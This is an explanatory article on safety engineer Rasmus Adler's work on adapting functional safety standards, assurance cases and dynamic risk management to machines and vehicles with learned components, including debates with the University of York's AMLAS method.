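# Rasmus Adler on adapting safety engineering to AI and autonomous systems

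## Who is Rasmus Adler, and why does he say existing safety standards do not fit learning systems?

Rasmus Adler is a safety engineer at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany. He works on machines and vehicles that operate without a human at the controls, such as mobile robots, farm machines and self-driving cars, and on the technical standards their makers follow. Functional safety is a mature engineering discipline that covers the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electronics and software working correctly. Engineers developed it for software that people write instruction by instruction. Many newer machines also contain data-driven components, which are software parts that learn their behaviour from examples. Much of Adler's published work examines how far functional safety still applies to these components.

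Adler has worked on the safety of software-intensive systems since 2006, according to his biography at ICT-AGRI-FOOD, a European network for research on digital farming. His doctoral thesis, *A model-based approach for exploring the space of adaptation behaviors* (2013), is about embedded systems that reconfigure themselves when a signal is faulty or the surroundings change. He then spent several years supporting safety engineering in industrial and research projects, where he learned the standards for cars, automation, railways and medical devices. He is program manager for autonomous systems and standardization officer at Fraunhofer IESE, according to the author note in Adler, Elberzhager and Balduf (2024), *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems*. He has also managed LOPAAS, a project on self-driving vehicles that Fraunhofer IESE (2021) announced with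 a sister institute and the University of York, and co-chaired the SafeAutonomy workshop (*Message from the Workshop Chairs*, 2025). He writes most of his papers with others, especially his IESE colleague Michael Klaes (Kläs in German), so few of the positions in them are his alone.

### The method he starts from

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives Adler's fullest explanation of why existing safety standards do not fit learning systems. The paper came out of a German project on testing and auditing AI, and it begins with how engineers make ordinary machinery safe.

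The work starts with a hazard and risk analysis, a systematic search for ways the machine can cause harm, with an estimate of how severe and how likely each is. ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machinery safety, lists hazard types for this search and sets out three steps, in order of precedence, for dealing with the results. Engineers first try to design the hazard away, for example by avoiding sharp edges or fitting a weaker motor so that a moving part cannot hit anyone hard. Where that is not enough, they add a protective device such as a light barrier, which shuts the machine down when someone interrupts its beam. For the remaining risk, they inform the user, for instance with a warning sign. A device that detects and handles misuse therefore takes precedence over a sign that warns against it.

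A light barrier can fail by doing nothing when someone walks through it. Shutting the machine down in the wrong situation can also be dangerous, as can a malfunction in a part that has no protective purpose. Adler and Klaes therefore say it makes sense to assess the risk of every way each function might fail. The greater the risk, the more the developers should do to prevent the failure.

Functional safety standards apply this principle through tables. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Developers use one table to determine the SIL from the risk, and others to find the measures they should apply for that SIL at each step of writing and testing the software. Different combinations of measures can satisfy the same SIL, so developers keep some freedom.

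### What he means by "autonomous" and "AI"

In a 2019 blog post for Fraunhofer IESE, Adler defined a system as automated if we know for sure how it will behave in a given situation, and wrote that "if we are unsure how it will behave, we speak of autonomy." By this test, most of what people called autonomous driving at the time was only automated, perhaps highly automated. Oddly, the same machine could count as automated for the team that built it and autonomous for everyone else. But the definition does highlight the unpredictability that troubles safety engineers. In his thesis, Adler had required that a safety-related system adapt predictably, with all its configurations fixed at design time, and an autonomous system in the 2019 sense cannot meet that condition. In the blog post, he proposed confining the unpredictable part with conventional monitoring software that engineers do understand.

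Adler and Klaes define an autonomous system more practically, as one that behaves in a very situation-specific way in a complex environment to reach predefined goals, depends little or not at all on an operator in critical situations, and contains some software that is hard to interpret. They call that software "AI", meaning parts that nobody programmed explicitly and that people can hardly interpret. An expert system with readable rules therefore falls outside their definition of AI, although the draft European AI Act of the time listed expert systems as AI. *Autonomous systems*, a later glossary entry from the Bavarian digital research institute bidt, which lists it among Adler's contributions, defines AI slightly more broadly, to include machine learning and, generally, every alternative to explicit programming.

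In a 2022 talk, *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme* ("The panel gap for AI systems", after the narrow gaps between car body panels that stand for German build quality), Adler was fairly blunt about the rival definitions in the international terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989. The standard defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs. Adler objected that every system generates outputs, whether energy, mass or information, so the condition excludes nothing. The standard also reserves its highest level of autonomy for systems that can change their own goals or intended domain of use. He asked whether such a system is not faulty by definition if humans set the goals. These definitions matter because a law or standard must identify the systems it applies to.

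### Where the method stops working

Adler and Klaes object that safe design often sacrifices too much usefulness, though they do not reject the three steps of ISO 12100. For example, the maker of a collaborative robot, an arm that works next to people without a fence, can permanently limit the speed and force of its gripper. This makes the robot safer but also slower, even when nobody is near it. A protective function could instead slow the arm only when a person comes close. Traditional protective devices are too simple for many such functions. A mobile robot, for instance, typically has an emergency stop but cannot perform an evasive manoeuvre.

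Adler and colleagues describe the same trade-off in lorries that drive in close convoy to save fuel. If the following lorry has no data on how hard the one in front can brake, its distance must be set for the best brakes possible, which usually makes it far too long. In a 2023 Fraunhofer press release, Adler said that worst-case calculations also force self-driving cars to drive more slowly. These examples concern the usefulness of worst-case design, not its safety. A factory that can work with a slow robot doesn't need a more sophisticated approach. The argument matters where a slow machine is not worth having, which Adler and Klaes think is very often the case for autonomous systems.

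A protective function that has to judge the situation depends on far more assumptions about its surroundings than a light barrier does, many of them implicit. To dodge a person, a robot must anticipate the speed and direction of that person and of every other obstacle nearby, and allow for whatever its sensors cannot see. Each of these calculations is valid only under certain conditions. Engineers have difficulty finding all the conditions, and even more difficulty making sure that they hold wherever a customer uses the machine.

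Another problem is that engineers may not foresee every situation. Adler and Klaes give the example of mobile robots in open work yards, where bicyclists and many other moving objects appear. If the engineers did not think of some type of moving object, the robot's evasive manoeuvre may be wrong for it. The robot would then be correctly following an unsafe specification, and testing against that specification cannot reveal the problem.

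The remaining objections concern the learned software itself. Developing a deep neural network that recognises objects involves different steps from developing a conventional program, and different measures for avoiding, removing and tolerating faults. The tables of IEC 61508 for conventional software therefore do not suffice. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, gives an example of the difference. Developers often take a network that someone else has trained and train it further for their own task. This changes the network's weights, and with them its behaviour, so any earlier validation no longer applies.

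Adler and Klaes consider adding tables to the standards that list the development steps for neural networks and state which measures apply at each SIL, but they see two obstacles. The new measures should be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for ordinary software at the same level. No one can check this, because the standards contain no metric for how effective the existing software measures are. IEC 61508 does set target failure probabilities for each SIL, but engineers apply them only to random hardware faults, such as a component wearing out. Software doesn't wear out; a programming error is present from the start and shows up whenever the right conditions occur. The standard therefore treats all software faults as systematic and assigns them no probability.

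If the hardware targets were applied to AI, a SIL 4 function could fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many state-of-the-practice measures. Those rates range from ten times the most lenient SIL 4 limit to 10,000 times the strictest.

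This comparison is somewhat harsher than necessary. SIL 4 is the strictest level in IEC 61508, and the targets relax tenfold with each step down. SIL 2 covers one failure in 100 to 1,000 demands, and SIL 1 covers one in 10 to 100. By error rate alone, the better classifiers would reach SIL 2. An error on a single image also need not become a failure on demand, because a camera captures an approaching person in many successive images and the system may recover from one miss. However, misses will tend to occur together if something about that person is unusual. The error range itself is a general statement from 2022, for which the two authors cite no source.

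*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a Siemens engineer's keynote on a German project for driverless regional trains, gives more recent figures for safety-critical perception. The project's target for detecting people and heavy obstacles on the track is about one failure in 100 demands, computed as the share of real obstacles the system misses. The project derived this target from the human driver rather than a SIL, aiming to be "overall as good as driver". This is a goal, not a measured result, and to reach it the design combines several detectors, some with AI and some without. The target is 100 to 1,000 times looser than SIL 4. That may well be acceptable for a train that rarely meets an obstacle, but it gives little reason to think the gap Adler and Klaes described has closed at SIL 4. Zeller also noted that no standard contains a generally accepted way to show that AI fulfils a SIL.

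Others working on trains and control systems have described similar difficulties. Thomas and Conrad (2025) found that traditional safety arguments do not carry over directly to learned perception in trains, because it is complex and a black box. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that data-driven methods can often provide only limited formal guarantees.

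### What the car standards cover

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, covers more than the kind of protective devices used in machinery. Any function that could contribute to violating a safety goal counts as safety-related, including functions such as steering that were not introduced for safety. These functions are typically more complex than a light barrier. Even so, Adler and Klaes judge that the standard's requirements do not sufficiently address functions that need a high degree of situational awareness. A car whose components all work as specified may still hit a pedestrian because its camera could not make them out against a low sun.

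ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses cases like this, where nothing has broken but the system has performance limits or insufficient situational awareness. Adler and Klaes were working from the preliminary edition, whose scope included driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the usual 0-to-5 scale, where a human still supervises. It contained a note that higher levels might need additional measures. Their criticism of its scope is now out of date, because the full 2022 standard covers levels 1 to 5.

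Their deeper objection applies to every edition. An auditor can check every document that a standard requires, but the reasoning from those documents to the conclusion that the car is safe stays implicit. That did little harm as long as the assumptions behind the standard were true, for example that a safety function is fairly simple and reacts in much the same way whatever is going on around it. When the assumptions fail, the reasoning has gaps, which are hard to find because nobody has written the reasoning down. They therefore propose that manufacturers write it down in a safety case.

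Established methods can still achieve quite a lot, judging by Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025). *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* describes how BMW obtained approval for its first level 3 system, one that drives by itself under set conditions. They used known methods from systems engineering, risk analysis and statistics, and covered hardware and software faults, performance limits and insufficient specifications in one framework. This counts against any claim that established methods are useless for automated driving, but it fits the narrower claim of Adler and Klaes rather well, because the BMW framework combines the methods in a new way.

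The standards have also changed since 2022. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, came out in 2024. Its closest counterpart for IEC 61508, ISO 22440, was still a draft in mid-2026, according to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. So it is no longer true for cars that functional safety standards do not consider AI, though it is still mostly true for machinery. Adler's wording has also become more cautious. In 2022, he and Klaes called it hardly possible to show compliance with a functional safety standard when AI performs a safety-relevant function. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), including Adler, write that existing standards offer specific guidance for conventional deterministic systems but "may not fully address" the complexities of AI.

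### Is AI the trouble, or the open world?

Even if all of this is right, machine learning may not be the main problem. In the position paper *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that current research and standards divide problems too strictly into "AI-related" and "non-AI-related". The group includes researchers from TU Braunschweig and engineers from several companies, including Mercedes-Benz and MAN. In their view, much of the difficulty with automated driving comes from the open context: developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet in its lifetime, however they write its software.

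They work through a hypothetical case in which an automated car is passing a row of parked vehicles too fast to brake for a pedestrian who is about to step out between two of them. They trace the hazard to the developers' failure to specify that hidden areas can contain pedestrians, an omission that would be just as dangerous in a car with hand-written rules. AI becomes relevant only at the next stage. If the car relies on learned models, the training data must contain examples with hidden areas, perhaps with labels. A hypothetical case cannot show what proportion of real hazards arises in this way, but it makes it plausible that engineers can do a good part of the safety analysis before anyone decides whether to use AI.

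Nolte and colleagues still attribute several difficulties to AI itself. Nobody can follow the inner workings of a model with up to trillions of parameters. Small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output. Developers have to argue that their data cover the situations that matter, and they have no accepted way to connect a model's performance scores to the safety of the whole car.

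Adler and Klaes already divide their list in nearly the same way. They put the hidden assumptions and the unforeseen situations under one heading, safety functions that act in a situation-specific way in a complex context, and explain it without mentioning AI. They put the missing measure of effectiveness and the unreachable failure rates under a separate heading about AI. If the robot in the work yard ran on readable, hand-written rules, only the objections under the AI heading would disappear. The robot would still have no manoeuvre for the vehicle no one had thought of.

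The criticism applies more strongly to Adler's definitions. By the 2019 test, that same rule-based robot is merely automated, since its engineers can work out what it will do in any situation they describe. Yet they still face the problem of the open yard, which comes from the situations they never describe. The 2022 definition also makes uninterpretable software part of what defines an autonomous system. A reader who goes by these definitions could easily conclude that AI causes the whole problem, which the list of problems doesn't support.

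## What does he propose in place of fixed tables of safety measures?

Adler and Klaes want manufacturers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, with evidence and stated assumptions. Their 2022 texts call it an assurance case. Safety cases are already well established in the nuclear, railway and medical industries, and Adler and Klaes don't present the idea as new. Their own contribution is mainly a structure for arguing about the safety of the parts of a machine that learn from data.

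### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case is a tree with a claim at the top, such as that the product is safe. A reasoning step connects this claim to lower claims from which it follows, and each of those can have its own reasoning step. In a short 2022 article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, the two authors use an electrical example. The product is safe only if the electrical hazard is under control. That requires an undamaged power cable, which requires adequate insulation. The branch ends where engineers can support a claim directly with evidence, such as a test result. Some steps hold only under assumptions, such as currents staying below a certain level, and the developers write these down beside the step.

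The top claim depends on who makes it. A supplier makes claims about a component's properties, a manufacturer about the safety of the whole machine in its intended use, and an operating company about the machine as the company actually uses it.

Adler and Klaes expect this explicit argument to expose gaps that compliance with a standard can hide. A standard may require engineers to use a certain technique for finding assumptions about the machine's surroundings, but using it doesn't show that they found every assumption that matters. In a safety case, the developers have to argue that the specific assumptions they found are complete. A reviewer can then ask whether the manufacturer has considered everything relevant about the place of use, and whether the supplier has considered how the manufacturer will integrate the component.

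The documents that a standard requires remain useful as evidence in the argument. Adler and Klaes believe that using them this way can reveal gaps both in the standard and in how a company applied it. That seems plausible, but it depends on the reviewers. An explicit argument gives them specific claims to challenge, but they still have to think of cases the developers forgot, such as a bicyclist.

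### Linking the supplier's case to the manufacturer's

One of their examples is a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. The supplier's top claim could be that this report is always correct if certain assumptions hold. If the component uses an infrared camera, one assumption is that workers have a certain temperature and that the camera can detect it through whatever they are wearing. No other component can make this true, so it becomes a limit on the machine's intended use, for example a rule about what workers may wear.

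A clothing rule is a fairly weak safeguard because it amounts to user information, which ranks last in ISO 12100's order of precedence. A manufacturer might do better to add a second kind of sensor. But through the safety case, the manufacturer at least learns of the problem before someone arrives in a thick winter coat.

Other components can satisfy some of the assumptions. The software that detects workers may depend on its input being free of certain failures, such as an old image presented as new. The camera's supplier can guarantee this in its own safety case, and the manufacturer checks that every such demand has a matching guarantee. The manufacturer thus builds its safety case from its suppliers' cases. Adler and Feth, who works for the sensor maker SICK, saw a further benefit for suppliers in that customers could use a sensor in critical applications its developers had not foreseen.

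To put this into practice, Adler and Klaes point to the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), a digital model with a formalised safety case at its core. The safety case links to the hazard and risk analysis, models of the system's architecture, and fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A reviewer can then trace an assumption to the analysis that produced it. For instance, if a fault tree shows that an old image could cause the system to miss a worker, the requirement for recent images can link to that branch.

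The DDI predates this proposal. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, writing without Adler, describe it in *WAP* (2021, first published in 2015) as a "living dependability assurance case" that the supplier issues with the component and maintains throughout its life. They wanted companies to be able to generate DDIs from the fault trees and other analyses they already had. They also wanted software to help trace the effects of design changes, since a company in the car industry may have to assure more than a thousand variants of a powertrain control system in a year. *DEIS* (2021), on a project that developed DDIs for industry, describes how manufacturers and suppliers exchange them. The manufacturer gives its suppliers dependability requirements, each supplier exports the argument for its component in a standard format, and the manufacturer combines the results with partly automated tools. The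 project forecast a strong gain in efficiency from this.

So the classic methods of safety engineering are still needed to provide the evidence. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues at the University of York take a similar view in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They write that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

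### The argument for a data-driven component

For the learned software itself, Adler and Klaes propose a generic argument that developers adapt to their own system. Developers first show that they have avoided data-driven components as far as reasonably practicable, by arguing that conventional safety-critical software could hardly do the same job. They then show that they have limited the consequences of each remaining component's failures as far as reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks on its output. The order is the same as in ISO 12100.

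Limiting the consequences makes the rest of the argument easier, because a component can fail more often if the rest of the system catches many of its errors. But it is rarely enough on its own. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, including Adler, write that it is often hardly possible to remove a data-driven component from the safety-critical path completely.

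The developers therefore argue for two more claims about each component: that the probabilities of its critical failures are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and that they meet a numerical target. ALARP alone is not enough, because a team could do everything practicable and still end up with a classifier that misses too many stop signs. Meeting the target is not enough either. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a new warning against a risk so low that people have always accepted it. Even a warning that often fails to sound is better than none, so the target would be lenient, and the developers could meet it without making improvements they could easily have made.

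The two claims draw on different phases of the component's life and on different data:

| Phase | Data | Supports ALARP | Supports the numerical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | – | yes | yes |
| Construction | training data | yes | no |
| Analysis | separate data for finding weaknesses | yes | no |
| Testing | unseen test data | no | yes |
| Operation | – | yes | yes |

During construction and analysis, developers can avoid and remove faults, but they cannot soundly estimate how often the remaining faults will cause a failure. Testing provides that estimate but does not improve the component. Operation supports both the handling of faults and the estimate, because a runtime monitor can catch some errors and the estimate holds only while the system stays within the tested conditions.

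The numerical target departs from IEC 61508, which sets none for software. Kläs and colleagues accept that software faults are systematic, but argue that some will remain and that developers can estimate how likely these are to become active. The target for the whole safety function could come from existing standards or from a comparison with the risk people face today. A conventional fault tree analysis then gives the data-driven component's share.

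They give a simplified example of a car that must recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. The developers want to be 99.99% confident that the probability of the component missing a sign without warning that it might be wrong is below 0.002. At a failure rate of 0.002, 100,000 test images of stop signs would produce about 200 such misses. The developers must observe fewer than 149 to have the confidence they want.

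This assumes that the car never leaves the conditions of the test. In reality it might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Nobody can test for everything outside the intended scope, so the authors assume that the component always fails there. If *p*<sub>test</sub> is the upper bound on the failure rate from testing and *p*<sub>out</sub> is the probability of use outside the scope, then

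*p*<sub>unsafe</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>test</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>out</sub>) + *p*<sub>out</sub>

With *p*<sub>out</sub> at 0.0005, the permitted *p*<sub>test</sub> falls from 0.002 to about 0.0015. Wrong labels in the test data lower it again, because the test may count a dangerous miss as a correct answer. The authors again assume the worst case and add the whole share of wrong labels to the failure rate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the permitted rate drops to 0.0005, a quarter of the original 0.002. Detecting likely errors during operation can offset some of this reduction.

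The calculation is useful because it quantifies the effect of poor data. The authors considered relying on ALARP here too, but practitioners had told them that data good enough to ignore the remaining errors would usually cost far more than is reasonable. Some of the inputs are much less certain than the formula suggests. Developers usually cannot derive *p*<sub>out</sub> from statistics alone and need expert estimates. The formula also has no term for test images that are unrepresentative of real streets, which the authors leave to future work. The argument is therefore weakest at measuring unforeseen situations, which caused so much trouble in the open work yard.

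### The dispute with York

The University of York has its own method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a template of claims for developers to fill in. In the data template, for example, the top claim is that the data are sufficient, and developers support it by showing that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

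According to the article for KAN, AMLAS does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. Wolny and colleagues, including Adler, describe a related problem, which was a reason for developing the argument from ALARP and a numerical target. In AMLAS, developers break a claim of sufficient safety down over many steps into claims such as sufficient quality of the training data and sufficient correctness of the trained model. This is meant to divide a hard question into parts that people can settle separately, but the claims depend on one another. How good the training data must be depends on how well the model copes with flaws in the data, so nobody can judge the data claim without looking at the model claim.

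This is a fair criticism of the claims about data and training, but less so of AMLAS as a whole. In York's own example, which also involves stop signs, the detector must find a sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, and the developers verify the finished model on data not used to develop it. Paterson and colleagues suggest setting the acceptable number of missed signs by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. A developer who follows AMLAS could end up with a numerical target much like the one Kläs and colleagues want.

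The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat training data. Under the ALARP claim, developers ask whether better data would be worth the cost, and they don't need to say how good the data must be in absolute terms. That is tidier, but deciding what is "reasonably practicable" also takes judgement. AMLAS has the better practical record. Paterson and colleagues list applications to emergency braking for pedestrians, wildfire detection from satellites and sepsis treatment, while Kläs and colleagues illustrated their argument with a simplified example and left trials on real systems for later.

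York does not seem to have replied. Paterson and colleagues do not discuss the objection, but two of their open questions come close to it: how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, and how to justify the desired properties of the data from a safety perspective.

In 2022, Adler and Klaes wrote that a project then under way aimed to integrate the approaches, and that researchers were examining how far their own structure could count as an instance of AMLAS. The project was LOPAAS, which included York. When it ended, Fraunhofer IESE (2024) reported contributions to ISO/PAS 8800 and other standards but did not mention a merged structure.

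*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023), by Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, including two co-authors from York, presents a tool that lets data scientists produce evidence for a safety case in the programming notebooks they use every day. In the example, they find traffic sign images that probably have the wrong label, then check and correct them to support an ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) claim about the test data. Jöckel and colleagues planned to connect the tool to York's software for AMLAS. This would let the two methods exchange evidence but would not settle which structure is better. In 2025, Wolny and colleagues still saw no consensus on which structure to use under which conditions.

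### What the workshop objected to

Adler and Klaes presented their proposal at a workshop of ExamAI, the German project their 2022 paper came from. The participants came from industry, the statutory accident insurers, and bodies for work safety and standardisation. They raised several problems with the proposal, and Adler and Klaes concede much of the criticism.

Different auditors may reach different verdicts on the same safety case, and Adler and Klaes have no real solution to this. A British framework, from the organisation Zenzic, sets out how to assess a case but not when to accept it. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in an argument, but Adler and Klaes cite a review that found no plausible justification for relying on any of them when deciding whether to deploy a critical system. They suggest that the claims about ALARP and the numerical target might serve as common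 criteria, which would reduce the disagreement but not remove it.

Trade secrets are another problem, because supplier, manufacturer and operator would all work on one connected argument. A supplier could reveal only the guarantees and assumptions of its component and hide the reasoning between them. Adler and Klaes reply that this has limits, because organisations with different knowledge find different counterarguments. In the infrared camera example, a manufacturer that sees only the list of assumptions can check each one but will struggle to notice that one is missing. Adler and Klaes call the conflict between secrecy and safety fundamental and say that safety takes priority in safety cases.

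They argue that a safety case can be cost-efficient because developers concentrate on what contributes to safety, but admit that a checklist requires less reasoning and can therefore be faster and cheaper. For a simple machine that the existing tables cover well, the checklist probably costs less.

Lack of expertise may be the hardest constraint. Writing or auditing a safety case for learned software requires a high level of skill in both safety engineering and data science. Both fields are short of staff, and the authors describe people with deep experience in both as extremely rare. They call for guidance on what a safety case for autonomous machinery should look like, and say that developing this guidance is still a research task. The notebook tool of Jöckel and colleagues helps a little, because data scientists can supply evidence without learning the safety engineers' software in depth,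 but it doesn't help the auditor who has to judge the result.

### Do safety cases work?

After a literature review, Wolny and colleagues had the impression that safety researchers agree on safety cases as the state-of-the-art approach for AI and autonomous systems. They concede that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, quoting a 2021 paper by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. Habli and Hawkins themselves favour safety cases and helped develop AMLAS. Wolny and colleagues respond that the evidence is also weak for many software engineering methods, because convincing experiments are laborious and expensive.

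That is a reasonable defence, but it applies equally to the SIL tables. Adler and Klaes had criticised the tables because nobody can say how effective their software measures are, yet it is also still unknown how much safer a machine becomes when its maker writes a safety case. A numerical target makes the performance of one component measurable, but the argument for the method as a whole still rests mostly on reasoning and expert agreement.

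Examples are also scarce. Wolny and colleagues found published safety cases so abstract that their use to practitioners is questionable. Researchers have worked through cases for cars, such as one on detecting pedestrians, but Wolny and colleagues found no detailed safety case for AI in machinery, even though ExamAI had recommended the method for that field. Adler and Klaes had suggested some reasons in 2022: machinery is generally less safety-critical and less complex than the systems for which engineers already write safety cases, and its makers need AI less in critical functions.

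Wolny and colleagues therefore propose to build a reference example for an autonomous machine and have a community, open to anyone, argue about it. The community would name the common types of argument, as safety engineers already do with "proven in use", and collect the counterarguments to each and the replies. It would also compare arguments that reach the same conclusion from the same evidence but are structured differently, which would directly test the disagreement over AMLAS. They had not yet chosen a machine and asked readers to suggest one.

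The example does not seem to have been published. Wolny works at BAuA, Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. In January 2026, the paper that proposed the example was still the newest entry on the publication list of BAuA's AI team in Dresden.

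## What must be shown before release, and what must be secured during operation?

Developers write most of a safety case before anyone uses the machine, and the case is weakest on situations nobody foresaw. Adler has long argued that part of the solution is what the machine does while running. In a 2019 blog post for Fraunhofer IESE, he wrote that, as things stood, "the only way to make autonomous systems demonstrably dependable" was to make sure their dependability does not rest on the parts we don't understand. Engineers do this by adding runtime monitors, which check the unpredictable behaviour and keep it within safe limits.

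His reasoning depends on what counts as a defect. In an automated system, a defect is a deviation from programmed behaviour, so engineers can trace it. An autonomous system has no detailed program to deviate from, and its defects are decisions that turn out to be wrong. The monitor is only automated, so engineers can understand it and argue that it is dependable.

Suppose a warehouse robot chooses its route with learned software, while a conventional program stops the motors whenever a laser scanner detects an obstacle within two metres. The stop works the same way whatever route the software chooses. Before release, the developers would have to show that the stop works and that two metres is enough, but they would have to show much less about the learned software.

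Two metres has to be enough for the fastest walker and the heaviest load, so the robot is sometimes more cautious than it needs to be and stops even for someone who is walking away from it. In Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), Adler described a pedestrian suddenly appearing on the left of a car and a cyclist on the right. He said that it is difficult to assess several such risks correctly at once, and that he wanted cars to understand risk without overestimating all of them. If the car must assume that both people will move into its path as fast as they physically can, it cannot steer away from one without steering towards the other, so it can only brake hard or crawl past. A human driver might see that the pedestrian has stopped to wait, and leave the cyclist a little more room.

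### How dynamic risk management works

Instead of fixed worst-case limits, Adler and his colleagues propose dynamic risk management, in which the machine estimates and controls the risk of its current situation. Before the blog post, Feth, Adler and Schneider (2018) had argued that systems facing frequent change and unknown surroundings need to assess and manage their own risks. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), by Schneider, Reich and colleagues including Adler, describes the process as a loop that the machine repeats throughout its operation.

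The machine first collects information about its surroundings, from its own sensors and possibly from roadside equipment or other machines. It also monitors its own condition, for example whether a sensor has failed.

The software then estimates the risk from features of the situation that engineers have selected beforehand. It observes these features, projects how they will develop and rates the danger of the result. An earlier IESE method used measures of collision risk that had to work in every situation, so it ignored road layout, weather, traffic rules and how road users react to each other. Its successor, SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment), takes these into account. It uses a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by conditional probabilities, so that new evidence about one changes the estimates for others. LOPAAS, the project on self-driving vehicles, also used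 such networks. In principle, a car can then assess the pedestrian and the cyclist together without assuming the worst case for both.

The machine must also determine what it can currently do. IESE developed conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) for this purpose. Each certificate lists several possible guarantees and the conditions under which each holds. Safety experts or an authorised body review the certificate and its supporting argument before release. During operation, the machine only has to check which conditions are true, using simple yes-or-no logic.

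Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a round baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use, or how reliably that tractor prevents unwanted acceleration, so it writes the possibilities into the certificate as conditions. When the farmer connects the machines, the tractor and any additional sensors send their guarantees to the baling application, which then determines what it can guarantee and may set a maximum speed. In the example, manufacturers have agreed that this application is responsible for the whole combination. That responsibility has to be assigned because machines that are safe separately may not be safe together.

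Adler and Klaes mention a related idea, a runtime version of the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI). A DDI is a machine-readable safety case that a supplier delivers with a component. With the runtime version, the machines would match demands with guarantees themselves during operation, including with partners their makers did not know about.

In the last step, the machine adjusts its behaviour to the estimated risk and its current capability. Some self-driving cars could follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, rules for keeping safe distances whose parameters developers fix in advance. Human drivers break these rules quite often in ordinary traffic, so a car that obeys them can be overly cautious. Schneider and colleagues point out that this caution does not necessarily make the car safer and may make it less safe. They propose adjusting the parameters while the car drives.

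### What the projects found

LOPAAS was the main attempt to apply this approach to automated driving. It had a budget of three million euros over three years, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonome Systeme erfordern Paradigmenwechsel im Safety Engineering* (2021). The partners worked on safety concepts for robotaxis and for highway pilots, which take over driving on well-mapped motorways in simple weather, and examined the concepts in highway scenarios.

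When the project ended in June 2024, Fraunhofer IESE (2024) reported that the partners had built a reference safety architecture. Adler said that vehicles could now make decisions "close to the way humans react", for example when a lorry suddenly stops on the motorway. The announcement gives no speeds, collision rates or counts of needless braking, which would be needed to tell whether the cars became faster, safer or both. A year earlier, Adler had said that the method worked "very well" in simple environments such as warehouses, but that the team still had to optimise it for complex traffic.

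*Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) describes work with the Japanese company Hitachi on mobile robots that share a warehouse with people. Adler was not among the authors. Existing safety concepts either separate robots and people completely or stop the robot when its planned path crosses a risk area around a worker, and engineers size that area for the worst case. The new models can use the worker's current task, or how people have previously moved at that spot, to determine whether braking is necessary.

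Fraunhofer IESE reports a predicted 20% reduction in the robots' movement time where people and robots move in similar directions. The prediction concerns only efficiency, and the case is rather favourable because a worst-case limit is especially wasteful when the person is walking the same way as the robot. Still, Hitachi planned to use the method in driverless forklifts, according to Adler in 2023.

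A safety layer that is sometimes too cautious may still be acceptable. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a separate project with Hitachi in which Fraunhofer IKS, the other Fraunhofer partner in LOPAAS, found that its safety layer sometimes intervened when the AI could have finished safely on its own. Statistical analyses suggested that the loss of productivity was acceptable. Comparable evidence for road vehicles is still mostly missing. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* describes a project in which IESE and the university in Kaiserslautern set out to evaluate dynamic risk assessment in simulation and on a real shuttle bus, but it gives no results.

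### Does the monitor need learned software too?

A monitor that stops for any nearby obstacle needs only a distance measurement, but one that decides whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road has to recognise the pedestrian and predict what they will do. Schneider and colleagues accept that this often requires AI-based perception, and that the risk assessment may use AI models as well. The monitor could therefore contain the same kind of component it was meant to guard against. Schneider and colleagues leave open whether safety measures for AI models can ever match the ones engineers already have for ordinary programs.

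Their solution is to use several layers. The outer layers can be sophisticated and may contain learned models that do not meet the usual requirements for safety functions. Behind them, engineers use traditional methods to build a simple "last layer of defense" that is responsible for safety. Ideally, the outer layers work so well that the last one rarely has to act.

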